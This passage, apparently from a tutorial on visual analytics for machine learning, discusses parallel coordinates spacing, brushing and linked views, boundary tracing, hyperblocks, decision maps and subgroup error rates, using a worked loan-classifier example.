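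*Impacts of aspect ratio on task accuracy in parallel coordinates* (Garner, Burton and Johansson Fernstad, 2024, revised 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on axis spacing. The study tested aspect ratios, the distance between two axes divided by their height, of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. All the plots were static and had four axes.

In the first task, 200 people judged the correlation between two neighbouring axes in plots with either 40 or 160 lines. They chose among seven answers, from strongly negative through zero to strongly positive. Most rated their own knowledge of statistics and visualisation as moderate or low. With 40 lines and a ratio of 0.25, they read a true correlation of 0.76 as about zero on average. At a ratio of 1, the researchers put the typical reading at about 0.25, and at a ratio of 4 it was about 0.65. Spacing made little difference to strong negative correlations,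 because the lines formed a clear X at any width.

Very wide spacing caused the opposite mistake. At a ratio of 4, people tended to see a positive correlation of about 0.4 between columns that had none, and the effect was especially strong with 160 lines. This is probably because stretching a plot sideways flattens all its lines, and flat lines look parallel. Garner and colleagues consider such false alarms less serious in exploration, where an analyst can check a suspected relation by other means. That is reasonable if she does check. Missing a real relation may be worse, because nothing prompts her to look again.

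In the second task, 48 people followed one line from the first axis to the last and typed in its final value. An answer counted as correct if it was within 2 points on a scale from 0 to 50. With 10 or 20 lines, people were most accurate at a ratio of 1. With 40 lines, they did about equally well at 0.5 and 1, but the odds of a correct answer at a ratio of 4 were about a tenth of those at 1. The researchers dropped plots with 160 lines because very few people in a pilot test traced them correctly. The values in the plots were random, which may have made tracing harder than in data where most lines follow a few common paths. Nearly three quarters of the participants had never used parallel coordinates.

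So the best spacing depends on the task. Garner and colleagues suggest a ratio of 2 for judging correlations when the number of lines is unknown, and between 0.5 and 1 for tracing. For a plot with many axes, the width of the screen often limits the spacing. Ten axes spread over 1,920 pixels are about 213 pixels apart, and if they are 800 pixels high, the ratio is 0.27, close to the ratio at which readers missed a correlation of 0.76. To raise the ratio, the analyst could shorten the axes or plot five columns at a time.

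These results may not carry over fully to interactive plots. An analyst who can click on a line to highlight it does not have to trace it by eye, so the lender's 2,000 lines are not as hard to read as the dropped task suggests. But she still uses the unhighlighted plot to decide where to click, and she may never notice a relation that isn't visible there.

### When another display works better

A scatterplot is usually better than a parallel coordinates plot for showing the relation between two columns. In *Judging Correlation from Scatterplots and Parallel Coordinate Plots* (Li, Martens and van Wijk, 2010), 25 people reported the correlations they saw in both kinds of plot. They could reliably tell apart twice as many levels of correlation in scatterplots as in parallel coordinates plots, where they were also biased towards reporting negative correlations.

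Harrison and colleagues later tested nine kinds of chart with 1,687 people recruited online. Each person saw two charts of the same kind and picked the one with the higher correlation. The researchers made the task harder after each right answer and easier after each wrong one to find the smallest difference that the person noticed about three times out of four. In their fitted model, for positive correlations around 0.5, this difference is about 0.09 in a scatterplot and 0.24 in a parallel coordinates plot. For negative correlations, parallel coordinates plots did as well as scatterplots.

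Kay and Heer (2015), in *Beyond Weber's Law*, reanalysed the same answers, using a model that allowed for differences between people and including data that the first analysis had left out. They found that only scatterplots were precise in both directions and varied little from person to person. Their result strengthens the analysis but is not a new experiment. Quadri and Rosen (2021), in *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task*, observe that most findings of this kind are never replicated. The weakness with positive correlations is better supported than most, because Garner and colleagues found it again with different people and a different task.

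The size of the disadvantage is less certain. Harrison and colleagues used only square plots with 100 cases, and Garner and colleagues found that wider plots helped with 40 lines but made little difference with 160. None of these studies compared a wide parallel coordinates plot with a scatterplot. People also misread scatterplots. *Drawn correlations consistent with underestimation of perceived correlations from scatterplots* (Cui, Kini and Liu, 2024) reports that viewers commonly underestimate the correlation, for instance guessing 0.25 when it is 0.5. An analyst who needs the strength of a correlation should calculate it.

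Parallel coordinates plots are better for other tasks. Blumenschein and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were better at finding clusters, outliers and changes with them than with scatterplots. The plots also keep each applicant's values together on one line, unlike a set of separate scatterplots.

A histogram shows the distribution of a single column better than a parallel coordinates plot does, because a reader can't count the lines that pile up on an axis. An analyst who wants to know how many applicants score between 0.45 and 0.55, and so might get a different decision if the threshold moved slightly, can read the number from a histogram of the score. She can also combine the two plots, as Bok, Kim and Seo do in *Parallel Histogram Plots*, by attaching coloured histograms to the axes of the parallel coordinates plot to give an overview of all the data without clutter.

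A table is best for comparing exact rates between groups. Among the 2,000 applicants, 900 people in group A and 300 in group B would repay. If the classifier refused the same share of each, the plot would contain three times as many lines for refused good payers from A, and a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the classifier treats A worse. A table with each group's false negative rate, and the number of people it is based on, would show that the rates are equal.

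## Brushing a range and reading the linked views

A brush is a yes/no test that the software applies to every row. The brush on debts from 40% to 50% checks whether each of the 2,000 applicants has a debt in that range, including the endpoints. The colours in every plot then depend on which rows passed. An analyst can misread the colours if she loses track of the tests or of the people outside the selection.

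### From a drag to a redrawn screen

The software first converts the mouse positions at the start and end of the brush into values. On an axis 800 pixels high that runs from 0 to 100%, one pixel is 0.125 percentage points. A brush that seems to end at 50% may end at 49.9% and miss every applicant whose debts are exactly 50%. People often give round numbers on forms, so the analyst should check the brush's exact limits.

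Observable's *Brushable parallel coordinates*, a short program that runs in a web browser, keeps one range for each brushed axis. Whenever a brush moves, the program checks every row, gives the normal colour to those within all the ranges, and turns the rest light grey. It also moves the selected lines in front of the grey ones, which reduces overplotting. An axis without a brush imposes no condition, and conditions on different axes combine by AND, so brushing another axis can never enlarge the selection.

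Some programs allow several ranges on one axis, and these combine by OR. If the analyst brushes two ranges of debt and one range of years in the job, the test might be:

(debt from 20% to 30% OR debt from 40% to 50%) AND years from 0 to 2

The refused applicant from the first section, with debts of 45% and two years in her job, passes both tests. The second applicant, with debts of 20% and eight years in his job, passes the debt test but fails the other, so his line turns grey.

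This logic can also select people the analyst did not want. Suppose she wants applicants with low incomes and high debts, and also those with high incomes and low debts. If she draws a low range and a high range on both axes, she also gets people who are low on both or high on both, because the software tests each axis separately. She needs to make two selections and then join them. *Boxer* keeps two selections active at a time, one cyan and one magenta, and the user can unite them, intersect them or subtract one from the other.

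Once the software knows which rows passed, it redraws the other views. Heer, Moritz and Pechuk (2025), in *Mosaic Selections*, describe a system in which every chart, table and menu gets its data from a database query, and a brush adds its test to those queries. One of their examples links two histograms of 44.8 million US flights, one of arrival delays and one of departure times. When the user brushes delays of an hour or more, the software recounts only those flights by departure hour, and the departure histogram shifts towards later times.

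A linked view can either highlight the selected rows or filter out the others. With highlighting, a bar keeps its full height and part of it changes colour, so the analyst can still see how many cases the bar contains. Filtering removes the other cases, so she can no longer see the total she would need to work out a rate.

The plots on one screen may also show different sets of rows. In the flights example, the brush filters the other histogram but not its own, so the user can still see the data outside the brush and move the brush there. This is called cross-filtering. Heer and colleagues also map 1.3 billion New York taxi trips, with one brush on pickup time and another on pickup location. The pickup map shows trips from the chosen hours, while the drop-off map shows only those that also began in the chosen area. This difference matters when comparing counts between the two maps.

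Heer and colleagues cite experiments in which slowing redraws by an extra half second led people to explore less and form fewer hypotheses, and they aim for updates within a tenth of a second. That speed is easy to reach with 2,000 applicants. To reach it with millions of rows, their system counts the cases in small bins beforehand and adds up the bins as the brush moves.

Users also lose track of what they have selected. *FluidViews* (2026) describes this as a persistent weakness of early linked-view tools, in which a brief highlight was often the only sign of a connection between distant plots. In *A Multi-Technique Approach for Improving Summary Polar Diagrams* (2026), which concerns a different kind of plot, the expert testers had more trouble with brushing than with any other interactive feature, and one could not tell how to reset the view. If the lender's analyst forgets that a brush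 on years in the job is still active, every later count will describe only part of her applicants. A written list of the active tests, with the number of selected rows beside it, guards against this. *Boxer* describes each selection in words and keeps a history of earlier ones.

### Selecting by slope or by sketch

A range brush compares one column with fixed limits, so it cannot select cases by how two columns relate. Hauser, Ledermann and Doleisch met this problem in *Angular Brushing of Extended Parallel Coordinates* when they wanted to select the points in simulated fluid flows where the velocity in one direction exceeded the velocity in another. With their angular brush, the user marks a range of slopes between two neighbouring axes, and the software selects the cases whose line segments have those slopes.

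If a case sits at height h1 on the left axis and h2 on the right axis, and the axes are a distance w apart, its segment has slope (h2 − h1)/w. An angular brush therefore selects cases by the difference h2 − h1. In a scatterplot it selects a diagonal band, whereas two range brushes select a rectangle.

The difference between two columns is most meaningful when they have the same unit and scale. If the lender plots the scores of two classifiers side by side, an angular brush on rising segments selects the applicants who get a higher score from the second classifier. Between income and debt, the selection depends on the axis limits, because they change the slopes. An applicant with an income of 40,000 and debts of 30% has a falling segment when the debt axis ends at 100% and a rising one when it ends at 50%.

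Sahann, Gajic and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Angular Brushing of Parallel Coordinate Plots*, let users select lines by starting value and slope in one drag. The idea came from work with student grades, where users wanted to see which students with a given grade in one course did better in the next. The user clicks on a value and drags away from the axis, and only the lines that run in that direction stay selected. Dragging further narrows the range of slopes. Ten people rated the method 4.3 out of 5 for intuitiveness, but some asked to see the selected area. The researchers added a triangle to mark it, and a second test with four people gave slightly higher scores. Neither test set any tasks, so the ratings do not show whether people selected the lines they meant to.

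In *Smart Brushing for Parallel Coordinates*, Roberts, Laramee and colleagues let the user select a pattern across many axes by sketching a line. The user clicks once on each axis of interest, and the software joins the clicks and puts a range around each one, which the user can widen or narrow with the mouse wheel. The selection is the same as with separate range brushes combined by AND, but the user can also drag the whole pattern up or down while pinning one range in place.

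Researchers tried this on records from a call centre with almost five million calls in a month. The company had counted a call as abandoned only if the caller never reached an agent. The researchers sketched a pattern of long waits followed by less than ten seconds with an agent, and found another kind of abandoned call.

The method is "smart" because it guides the user during the drag. A small histogram on the brush shows which way the selected lines run towards the next axis, and arrows show how many lines lie above and below the brush. The software can also place the brushes itself, around the mean or the densest part of each axis. This helps someone who wants to see typical cases, but people whom a classifier treats unusually may be among the grey, unselected lines. Three data experts from the company, which helped fund the work, liked the sketching and said that the histograms needed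 explaining. Roberts and colleagues did not measure whether people worked faster or more accurately with these brushes than with ordinary ones.

All these brushes have hard edges, so an applicant with debts of 39.9% can turn grey while one with 40% is highlighted. Hauser and colleagues also offer smooth brushing, which gives cases just outside the edge a degree of interest between 0 and 1 and draws them more faintly. *ProbeScout* similarly grades images in its initial ranking by multiplying their support for each required attribute, so an image ranks high only if it has reasonable support for all of them. Grades help the analyst find near misses, but hard edges are simpler for calculating an error rate, which counts each person as either in or out of the group.

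### How fast a selection shrinks

Suppose k brushes on different axes each cover a share p of n cases. If the columns are independent, about n × p^k cases pass all the brushes. With 2,000 applicants, three brushes that each cover a fifth of them leave about 2,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 16. The table is also based on the assumption that the brushed columns are unrelated to repayment and to group.

| Brushes | Applicants selected | Of these, would repay | Of these, would repay and in group B |
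|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 300 |
| 1 | 400 | 240 | 60 |
| 2 | 80 | 48 | 12 |
| 3 | 16 | about 10 | 2 or 3 |

With two good payers from group B, the false negative rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. With twelve, one more refusal changes the rate by about eight points, and a gap between such small groups can easily arise by chance. Three brushes would each have to cover about 58% of the cases to leave 400 applicants. A sketch covering half the cases on each of six axes would leave about 31.

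Columns in real data are rarely independent. If applicants with low incomes tend to have high debts, brushing the lowest fifth of incomes and the highest fifth of debts leaves more than 80 people, and at most 400. Brushing the lowest fifth of both may leave almost nobody. The analyst cannot work out the count from the widths of her brushes, so she has to read it off the screen. A brush can also change the mix of people, for instance by leaving a larger share of group B in the selection, which complicates any explanation of a gap.

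### A group's share of the errors and its error rate

Among the 2,000 applicants, the classifier refuses 270 who would repay. If the analyst brushes "false negative" on the error axis, those 270 lines light up. On the linked group axis, 180 of them run to A and 90 to B, so group A looks twice as badly affected.

But A has three times as many good payers, as the previous section noted, and dividing by their number reverses the result:

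| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Would repay, but refused | 180 | 90 | 270 |
| Share of all refused good payers | 67% | 33% | 100% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 30% | 22.5% |

The brush on errors answers the question "Of the good payers whom the classifier refused, how many are in B?" Her question was "Of the good payers in B, how many did the classifier refuse?" The two answers are related by a simple formula:

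group's false negative rate = overall false negative rate × (group's share of the errors ÷ group's share of the good payers)

Group B has a third of the errors but only a quarter of the good payers, so its error rate is 22.5% × (1/3 ÷ 1/4) = 30%. A group's share of the errors means little until she compares it with the group's share of the people who could have suffered that error.

The rule is to brush the group and read the error rate, or to show both counts and rates. For a false negative rate, she must also brush "would repay" on the true label axis. With both brushes on group B, the screen shows 300 lines, and the bar for refusals contains 90 of them. If she forgets the second brush, she will divide 90 by all 500 applicants in B and get 18%, against 12% in A. These percentages are the share of all applicants in each group whom the classifier wrongly refuses, which, unlike the false negative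 rate, also depends on the base rate.

Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models* calls the two quantities "error rate", the share of a group's cases that the model gets wrong, and "error coverage", the share of all errors that fall in the group. Microsoft's dashboard shows error rate as a shade of red and error coverage as how full a shape is, with the number of cases alongside. Its error rate counts wrong decisions of every kind, so the lender would still have to separate refused good payers from accepted bad ones. Coverage is useful for judging a change that helps only one group. Two thirds of the refused good payers are in A, so a change that helped only B would leave most of them refused.

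One worked example in *Boxer* compares three classifiers that predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, will commit another crime within two years. One classifier scored highest on every overall measure. The researchers selected the Caucasian and the African-American defendants in a histogram of race and read the results for each group. The classifier's accuracy was similar for both, but its errors were mostly missed reoffenders among Caucasian defendants and mostly false alarms among African-American defendants. When the researchers narrowed the African-American selection to women, the classifier had identified none of those who reoffended. The test set had only about 1,230 people, so this last selection was probably small.

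Even careful descriptions can leave the denominator unclear. Gleicher and colleagues described the errors of their heart disease classifier as "evenly distributed across sexes". This could mean that men and women had the same error rate or the same number of errors. Equal numbers of errors give equal rates only if the test set has as many men as women.

### Errors near 1642

*Boxer* also describes a case in which starting from the errors worked. The researchers trained classifiers to tell whether an English document dates from before or after 1642, the year the English Civil War began, from its counts of the 500 most common words. They sampled 12,000 documents and held out 3,600, half from each side of the date. Only 15% of the training documents were from before 1642. They examined a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes, because it did best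 on every measure except recall (the share of positive cases that a classifier identifies).

They expected mistakes near the dividing line, since a document from 1640 probably resembles one from 1645. To check, they clicked the part of a bar that represented the classifier's errors, which highlighted the same documents in a linked histogram of dates. The periods contained very different numbers of documents, so they normalised the histogram, making every bar the same height so that its coloured part showed the error rate. Most of the errors were in the bars near 1642. Classifiers that had not adjusted to the lopsided training data also made many errors in earlier periods.

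The researchers next checked whether document length could explain the errors, because many short texts, such as legal decrees, appeared around the time of the war. They selected the shortest documents and, separately, the documents from the years around 1642. After normalising, they found that short documents were over-represented in those years, which fits this explanation. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Bias and Data Discovery*, an online walkthrough of the same case, stops here, and a reader could easily conclude that short documents caused the errors.

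The researchers then intersected the two selections, compared the result with the errors, and found that the classifier did better on short documents than on long ones. The many short documents therefore cannot explain the cluster of errors near 1642, and if anything they made it smaller.

Gleicher and colleagues later returned to the collection with a new sample of 2,500 documents and different classifiers. Documents from just before and just after 1642 had scores close to the threshold, which the researchers thought fit a gradual change in the language better than a sudden one. This time the shortest documents (under 150 words) also had middling scores, while long ones more often had confident scores.

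A classifier can be right about a document without being confident, so that result need not conflict with the earlier one. Also, the two selections of "shortest" documents may not overlap. The walkthrough selects documents whose log length is between 5 and 7. If those are natural logarithms, the range is about 150 to 1,100 words, which excludes every document that the later paper counted as shortest.

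## Tracing a decision boundary with brushes

Brushes can also show where a classifier's prediction changes. For example, the lender's analyst may want to know how much debt an applicant with a given income can have before the classifier rejects them.

### Closing in on the threshold

She begins by brushing the score axis from 0.45 to 0.55, a narrow band around the threshold. In the lender's formula, these scores come from sums z between −0.2 and 0.2. For any of the highlighted applicants, a change of 5,000 in income, five percentage points in debt or two years in the job would change the answer.

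She then looks at where these lines cross each axis. If they all crossed the debt axis between 35% and 40%, the classifier would mostly be applying a debt limit. If they spread over every axis, as they can with the lender's classifier, no single input decides the answer, and the segments between neighbouring axes show how one input makes up for another.

Next she clears the score brush, puts narrow brushes on all the inputs except one, and slides a brush along the remaining axis while she watches the share of people accepted. Among people with incomes from 25,000 to 35,000 and zero to four years in the job, the classifier accepts everyone with debts below 25% and refuses everyone with debts above 45%. Without the brushes on income and years in the job, the share accepted would fall slowly along most of the debt axis.

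Narrower brushes locate the change more exactly. With incomes from 28,000 to 32,000 and one to three years in the job, the change falls between debts of 30.5% and 39.5%. But if the 2,000 applicants were spread evenly over the axes, the wider pair of brushes would leave about 40 applicants selected and the narrower pair only eight.

Some classifiers have no cases in the band. A single decision tree gives the same score to every case that reaches the same leaf, so its scores might jump from 0.2 to 0.9. The analyst then has to look for similar applicants who received different decisions.

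### Three toy models

How much this procedure reveals depends on the shape of the boundary. In the three toy models below, the inputs are unrelated to each other and spread evenly from 0 to 1.

One classifier accepts a case when x1 + x2 exceeds 1. If the two axes are side by side, each case's line is at height (x1 + x2)/2 midway between them. Accepted lines are therefore above ½ at that point and refused lines are at or below it, so an analyst who colours the lines by decision can read the rule from the plot.

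The place where the colours meet also shows the weights. If a classifier accepts when w1 · x1 + w2 · x2 > c, and both weights are positive, then by the formula for crossing lines the colours meet w2/(w1 + w2) of the way from the first axis to the second, at height c/(w1 + w2). For x1 + 2 · x2 > 1.5, that is two thirds of the way across, at height ½. If the weights have opposite signs, the lines of cases on the boundary meet between the axes only after the analyst flips one axis.

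The lender's weights for income and debt have opposite signs. With the debt axis flipped, the two inputs count equally on the plot's scales, so the meeting point is midway between the two axes, at height 0.5 − 0.0125 × years in the job. For someone with two years, the height is 0.475, and the line of the refused applicant from the first section passes below it, at 0.425. Because applicants have been in their jobs for different lengths of time, the point spreads into a vertical streak from 0.25 to 0.5. Brushing a narrow range of years shrinks the streak again.

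The clean division depends on the order of the axes, and it disappears if an axis for an unrelated column x3 stands between x1 and x2. The classifier then accepts two thirds of the lines that pass above ½ midway between x1 and x3, and one third of those that pass below. The analyst can still tell that x1 matters, but she can't see the rule.

Another classifier accepts a case when both inputs are above ½ or both are below ½. Any brush on one axis shows 50% accepted, because for any value of x1, half of the cases have an x2 on the same side of ½. An analyst who checked the inputs one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Brushing the upper half of both axes shows 100% accepted, and brushing the upper half of one and the lower half of the other shows 0%. If the axes are adjacent, the rule is also visible without brushes, because the lines for accepted cases stay in one half of the plot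 and the lines for rejected cases cross to the other.

With ten inputs, there are 45 pairs to check for a rule that depends on two inputs, and a rule can involve more than two. If a classifier accepts when an even number of three inputs are high, it accepts 50% of the cases selected by any brush on one or two of them. The analyst would have to find the right three inputs among 120 combinations.

The last toy classifier accepts when x1 + x2 + x3 exceeds 1.5. Brushing each fifth of the x1 axis in turn gives these shares:

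| Range brushed on x1 | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 32% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 68% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 82% |

The share rises steadily with no clean cut, even though the classifier has a sharp boundary, because the value of x1 at which the answer changes depends on the other two inputs. If they add up to 0.6, the answer changes at 0.9, and if they add up to 1.2, it changes at 0.3. Brushing the top fifth of two inputs gives 100% accepted, because their sum is already at least 1.6. With more inputs, brushing one of them reveals less about the boundary. If the classifier adds up ten inputs and accepts when the sum exceeds 5, brushing the top fifth of any one input gives only about 68% accepted.

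In real data, a gradual rise like this could mean that the classifier adds x1 to other inputs, or that it ignores x1 and uses a column that tends to be high when x1 is high. Brushing the data alone can't always distinguish the two.

### Boxes as rules

Range brushes on several axes together select the cases inside a box, and a box can serve as a rule. In the toy model that accepts two high or two low inputs, the boxes "x1 and x2 both above ½" and "x1 and x2 both below ½" describe everything the classifier accepts.

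Kovalerchuk and Hayes (2021), in *Discovering Interpretable Machine Learning Models in Parallel Coordinates*, call these boxes hyperblocks and build classifiers out of them. A hyperblock has a centre c and a side length L for each column, and a case x is inside it if |x_i − c_i| ≤ L_i/2 for every column i. In a parallel coordinates plot, it appears as a band that covers one interval on each axis. Two hyperblocks are separate if there is even one axis where their intervals don't overlap, so their bands can overlap on every other axis. The researchers' software, VisCanvas, can therefore draw them side by side.

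Decision trees also consist of boxes. Each split in a tree is a test such as "x1 > 5", and the tests on the path to a leaf define a range on each axis. If the axes run from 0 to 10, the branch "x1 > 5, x2 < 6, x3 > 2" is the box with x1 from 5 to 10, x2 from 0 to 6 and x3 from 2 to 10. All the branches of a tree share the same first test, while hyperblocks need no test in common and can overlap. Kovalerchuk and Hayes therefore describe sets of hyperblocks as more general than trees. A tree could reproduce any such set with more tests, so in practice the advantage of hyperblocks is a shorter description.

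Hyperblocks also leave gaps between them, whereas a tree divides up the whole space. Hayes and Kovalerchuk (2023), in *Parallel Coordinates for Discovery of Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, count the gaps as an advantage, because a tree's cut can lie far from any actual case, and the tree then makes confident predictions in regions where it has no data.

Their Hyper method builds the boxes from labelled cases:

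1. Each case begins as a box of zero size.
2. The software takes two boxes of the same class and draws the smallest box that contains both, using the lower of the two minimums and the higher of the two maximums on each axis.
3. It keeps the larger box only if no case of another class falls inside. When no box can grow any further, it has a set of "pure" boxes.
4. It can then merge boxes again while allowing a limited share of cases from other classes, such as 10%.

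Hyper gives a new case the class of the box it falls into. If the case falls outside every box, Hyper uses the class of the nearest box or a vote among several nearby boxes, or it can leave the case unclassified.

In 2021 the researchers tested this on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which has 683 cases, nine measurements and two classes, benign and malignant, and they published the same results again in 2023. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and uses each part to test a model built from the other nine. Average accuracy ranged from 93.3% to 97.6% across 18 versions of Hyper, compared with 92.9% for ID3, an early decision tree algorithm. The best version misclassified about 33 fewer cases than ID3, and the worst about three fewer. Picking the best of 18 versions on the same folds makes the method look better than it is, and a single ID3 tree is a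 weak baseline.

*Fully Explainable Classification Models Using Hyperblocks* (Snyder, Gallagher and Kovalerchuk, 2025) reports 96.6% accuracy for a simplified version of hyperblocks. On the same data, a random forest and a method that copies the label of the most similar known cases both reached 96.9%. The main argument for hyperblocks is therefore that they are easier to read.

To simplify a box, the software widens its range on one axis at a time to the full length and keeps each change if no case of another class enters the box. An earlier version needed about 38 boxes with 339 conditions in total to reach 97.7%, and the simplified one needs about ten boxes with 28 conditions. A single box with four conditions covers 93% of the benign cases. A doctor could check a rule that short, but Hayes and Kovalerchuk had only planned a study of whether experts can find and interpret the boxes themselves.

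In all these tests the boxes were themselves classifiers, built from true labels. An analyst could describe an existing classifier by running the same merging on its decisions. How well this works depends on the boundary, because the sides of the boxes are parallel to the axes. For the rule x1 + x2 > 1, the largest box that fits inside the accepted region covers half of it. Two more boxes raise the coverage to 75%, and four more after that to 87.5%. The boxes form a staircase along the slanted boundary, and a reader who sees seven rules may not notice that one rule about the sum x1 + x2 would replace them.

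### Where the data run out

With ten inputs, ten brushes that each cover a fifth of an axis select a box containing, on average, 2,000 × 0.2^10, or about 0.0002, applicants. There are nearly ten million such boxes, so the lender would need that many applicants to average one per box, and her 2,000 can occupy at most 0.02% of them. To outline the boundary, she would need applicants on both sides of it everywhere it passes.

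Real applicants cluster around the common combinations of income, debt and job history, which makes the problem less severe because the boundary matters little where nobody ever applies. But even the crowded region is sparse in ten dimensions. *Decision Boundary Visualization for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Sohns, Garth and Leitte, 2023) points out that the classifier can behave in any way between the known cases, and the cases alone don't show how it behaves there.

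This sparseness appeared in one hyperblock test, where Snyder and colleagues built boxes from 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels as columns. The 2,534 boxes contained only 70% of 10,000 new images, and the software had to classify the rest by their similarity to known cases. The boxes also had about 1.4 million conditions in total, too many for anyone to read.

### Asking the model about made-up cases

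The analyst can also give the classifier any input she likes and see the score. Rodrigues (2020) explains in the doctoral thesis *Visual Analytics for Machine Learning* why this is often the only way to find the boundary. A neural network's boundary depends on thousands or millions of weights, so in practice people find it by checking which labels the network gives to sample inputs.

An analyst can use made-up inputs to locate a point on the boundary precisely. She picks an accepted applicant and a refused one, scores an imaginary applicant halfway between them, and keeps the half in which the decision changes. After ten such steps, she has located the point to within a thousandth of the distance between the two people. For the two applicants in the first section, the point lies a seventh of the way from the refused one to the accepted one.

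The What-If Tool lets a user explore this kind of question by editing a case's values, running the classifier again and seeing how the prediction changes. Wexler and colleagues list testing a model in hypothetical situations among the tool's purposes. Editing values by hand suits a single concrete question, such as whether the refused applicant would have succeeded with less debt. Sohns and colleagues object that typing values into text fields is trial and error, so users can easily miss combinations they don't think of.

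A single-feature profile automates the search along one axis. The software varies one input over its whole range, keeps the others fixed, and draws the score as a curve. For the refused applicant, the curves cross 0.5 at the two values from the first section, an income of 40,000 and debts of 35%. Because nothing else changes, the profile separates the effect of an input from the effects of correlated columns, which brushing the data can't do reliably.

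Some software instead plots the average of all the cases' profiles, called a partial dependence plot. Averaging can hide a strong effect. In the toy model that accepts two high or two low inputs, every profile jumps at ½, but half of them jump from refusal to acceptance and the other half from acceptance to refusal, so the average is a flat line at 50%.

A profile can also mislead when it holds fixed something that would change in reality. The refused applicant owes 13,500, which is 45% of her income. The income profile keeps that ratio at 45%, so it shows her being accepted at an income of 40,000 with debts of 18,000, or 4,500 more than she owes now. If her debts stayed at 13,500, the ratio would fall as her income rose, to about 34% at 40,000, and the classifier would accept her at an income of about 34,300. Although the profile is calculated correctly, a bank that used it to advise her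 would set her target too high.

A real classifier can also have odd patches, as Sohns and colleagues found with a random forest trained to predict diabetes from eight inputs. The data came from 768 women, and the model was right about 80% of the time. It wrongly predicted that one diabetic woman was healthy, but her profile showed that it would have predicted diabetes if her body mass index had been one point higher. A program that searched for the smallest change that alters the prediction would have reported this one-point increase as the explanation. But at an index between 32 and 42, the model was more confident that she was healthy than it was at her actual index.

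The researchers attribute the patch to the training data, which probably contained several diabetic women with values like hers. They found a more stable answer by changing several inputs together. The prediction would change if her glucose rose above 155 or her body mass index above 47. They also found three changes that each made a diabetes prediction less likely but together produced one, a combination they could not have found from any set of single-feature profiles.

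In all these cases, the classifier does make the prediction shown for the made-up input, and the mistake is to treat that input as a possible person. Before relying on a boundary point, the analyst can check whether any real applicants are near it. She can't use made-up applicants to study the classifier's errors, because they have no true labels.

### Slices and decision maps

To see how two inputs act together, an analyst can vary both and colour each point of a two-dimensional plot by the classifier's output. This plot, a slice through the input space, shows the decision boundary as a line, including its corners and islands, even in regions with no data. But ten inputs form 45 pairs, and the slice for each pair holds the other eight inputs constant.

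Sohns and colleagues use a slanted slice instead. Their software takes about 100 of the real cases most similar to the person, half with the same prediction and half with a different one, and finds the two directions in which those cases vary most. It then lays the slice through the person along those directions. If blood pressure tends to rise with glucose among similar patients, moving across the picture raises both. The user can fix inputs that a person can't change, such as age. The software also draws the real cases on the slice, and where their colours differ from the background, the slice does not represent them well.

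Distances within a flat slice are true distances, but the nearest part of the boundary may lie outside it. One test compared each case's distance from the boundary in its slice with the distance found by an optimisation program. The correlations were 0.47 and 0.37 on two medical datasets, but only 0.17 and 0.10 on data from a robot and a space shuttle. For two older kinds of map, they were between −0.07 and 0.19. The slice is therefore useful for seeing the shape of the boundary near a case, but it is a poor guide to the smallest change that would alter the decision.

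A decision map is meant to show the whole classifier in one picture. The software places all the cases on a plane so that similar cases are close together, then trains a second model to convert any point on the plane back into a full set of inputs. It runs the classifier on the inputs for each pixel and colours the pixel by the predicted class. Unlike a slice, the map shows all the cases at once, and it also works for data such as images, where single columns mean nothing on their own.

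Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, examined three ways of making decision maps on data with between 3 and 784 columns. Each map showed only a curved surface through the space, essentially two-dimensional however many columns the data had. The lines on a map show only where this surface crosses the true boundary, and none of the methods positions its surface according to where the boundary is. One decision tree in their tests had two separate regions for the same class, and only one of the three maps showed both. Wang, Machado and Telea (2023) had earlier compared the three methods in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models* and found that none was best on every measure.

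A poor map can also make a good classifier look bad. In *ShapDBM*, Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026) trained a neural network to read house numbers in photographs with 95% accuracy. On an ordinary decision map, the regions broke into tiny islands, and only 25% of the cases landed on a map pixel with the colour of the class the network had given them, so a viewer would reasonably have suspected the network. When the researchers arranged the cases by how much each pixel in the photograph had contributed to the network's answer, the share rose to 85%. The calculation took about 21 hours, and on two other image datasets this method's share was about five points lower than that of ordinary maps. An analyst should ask for this share before reading a decision map, because it takes little computation and shows whether the map agrees with the classifier.

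Letting the user move the surface partly solves this problem. *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026), a method for image data, lets the user pick a real case and pull the surface towards it, so that over time the surface passes through parts of the space that a fixed one would miss. The user still sees only one surface at a time and has to decide where to move it.

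## Searching for groups the classifier treats worse

A decision boundary shows whom the classifier refuses, but not whether its mistakes affect some groups more than others. To find that out, the analyst needs the true labels and a list of groups to compare. She should start with groups she can name before seeing any results, then combine them, and only then use an algorithm that suggests groups.

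### Groups named in advance, and their combinations

The analyst will get most of the first groups to check from the law, the lender's policies and complaints about other lenders. These groups, such as women, older applicants or group B, are few, and she has a reason to check each one before she sees its error rate. In the loan example, the earlier table of false negative rates (20% in group A and 30% in group B) completes this step.

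The worst gap may appear only in groups defined by two attributes, as in the Gender Shades study. Cabrera and colleagues give an invented example in which accuracy is between 66.6% and 72.2% for every group that shares one feature, but as low as 40% for groups that share two. In *InsightBoard*, Chen and Grant (2026) trained a model on real data to find objects in road scenes. It scored 85.2% overall, but 94.8% for men in daytime and 59.3% for women at night. The paper reports only these two extremes, so a reader can't tell how much of the gap comes from darkness alone. An analyst should look at all four combinations of gender and time of day.

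### Why brushing by hand cannot cover the combinations

Suppose the lender's file had ten attributes with three values each, such as low, middle and high income. An analyst can define a subgroup by fixing the values of one, two or three attributes.

| Attributes fixed | Choices of attributes | Combinations of values | Subgroups | Average number of good payers in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 30 | 400 |
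| 2 | 45 | 9 | 405 | 133 |
| 3 | 120 | 27 | 3,240 | 44 |

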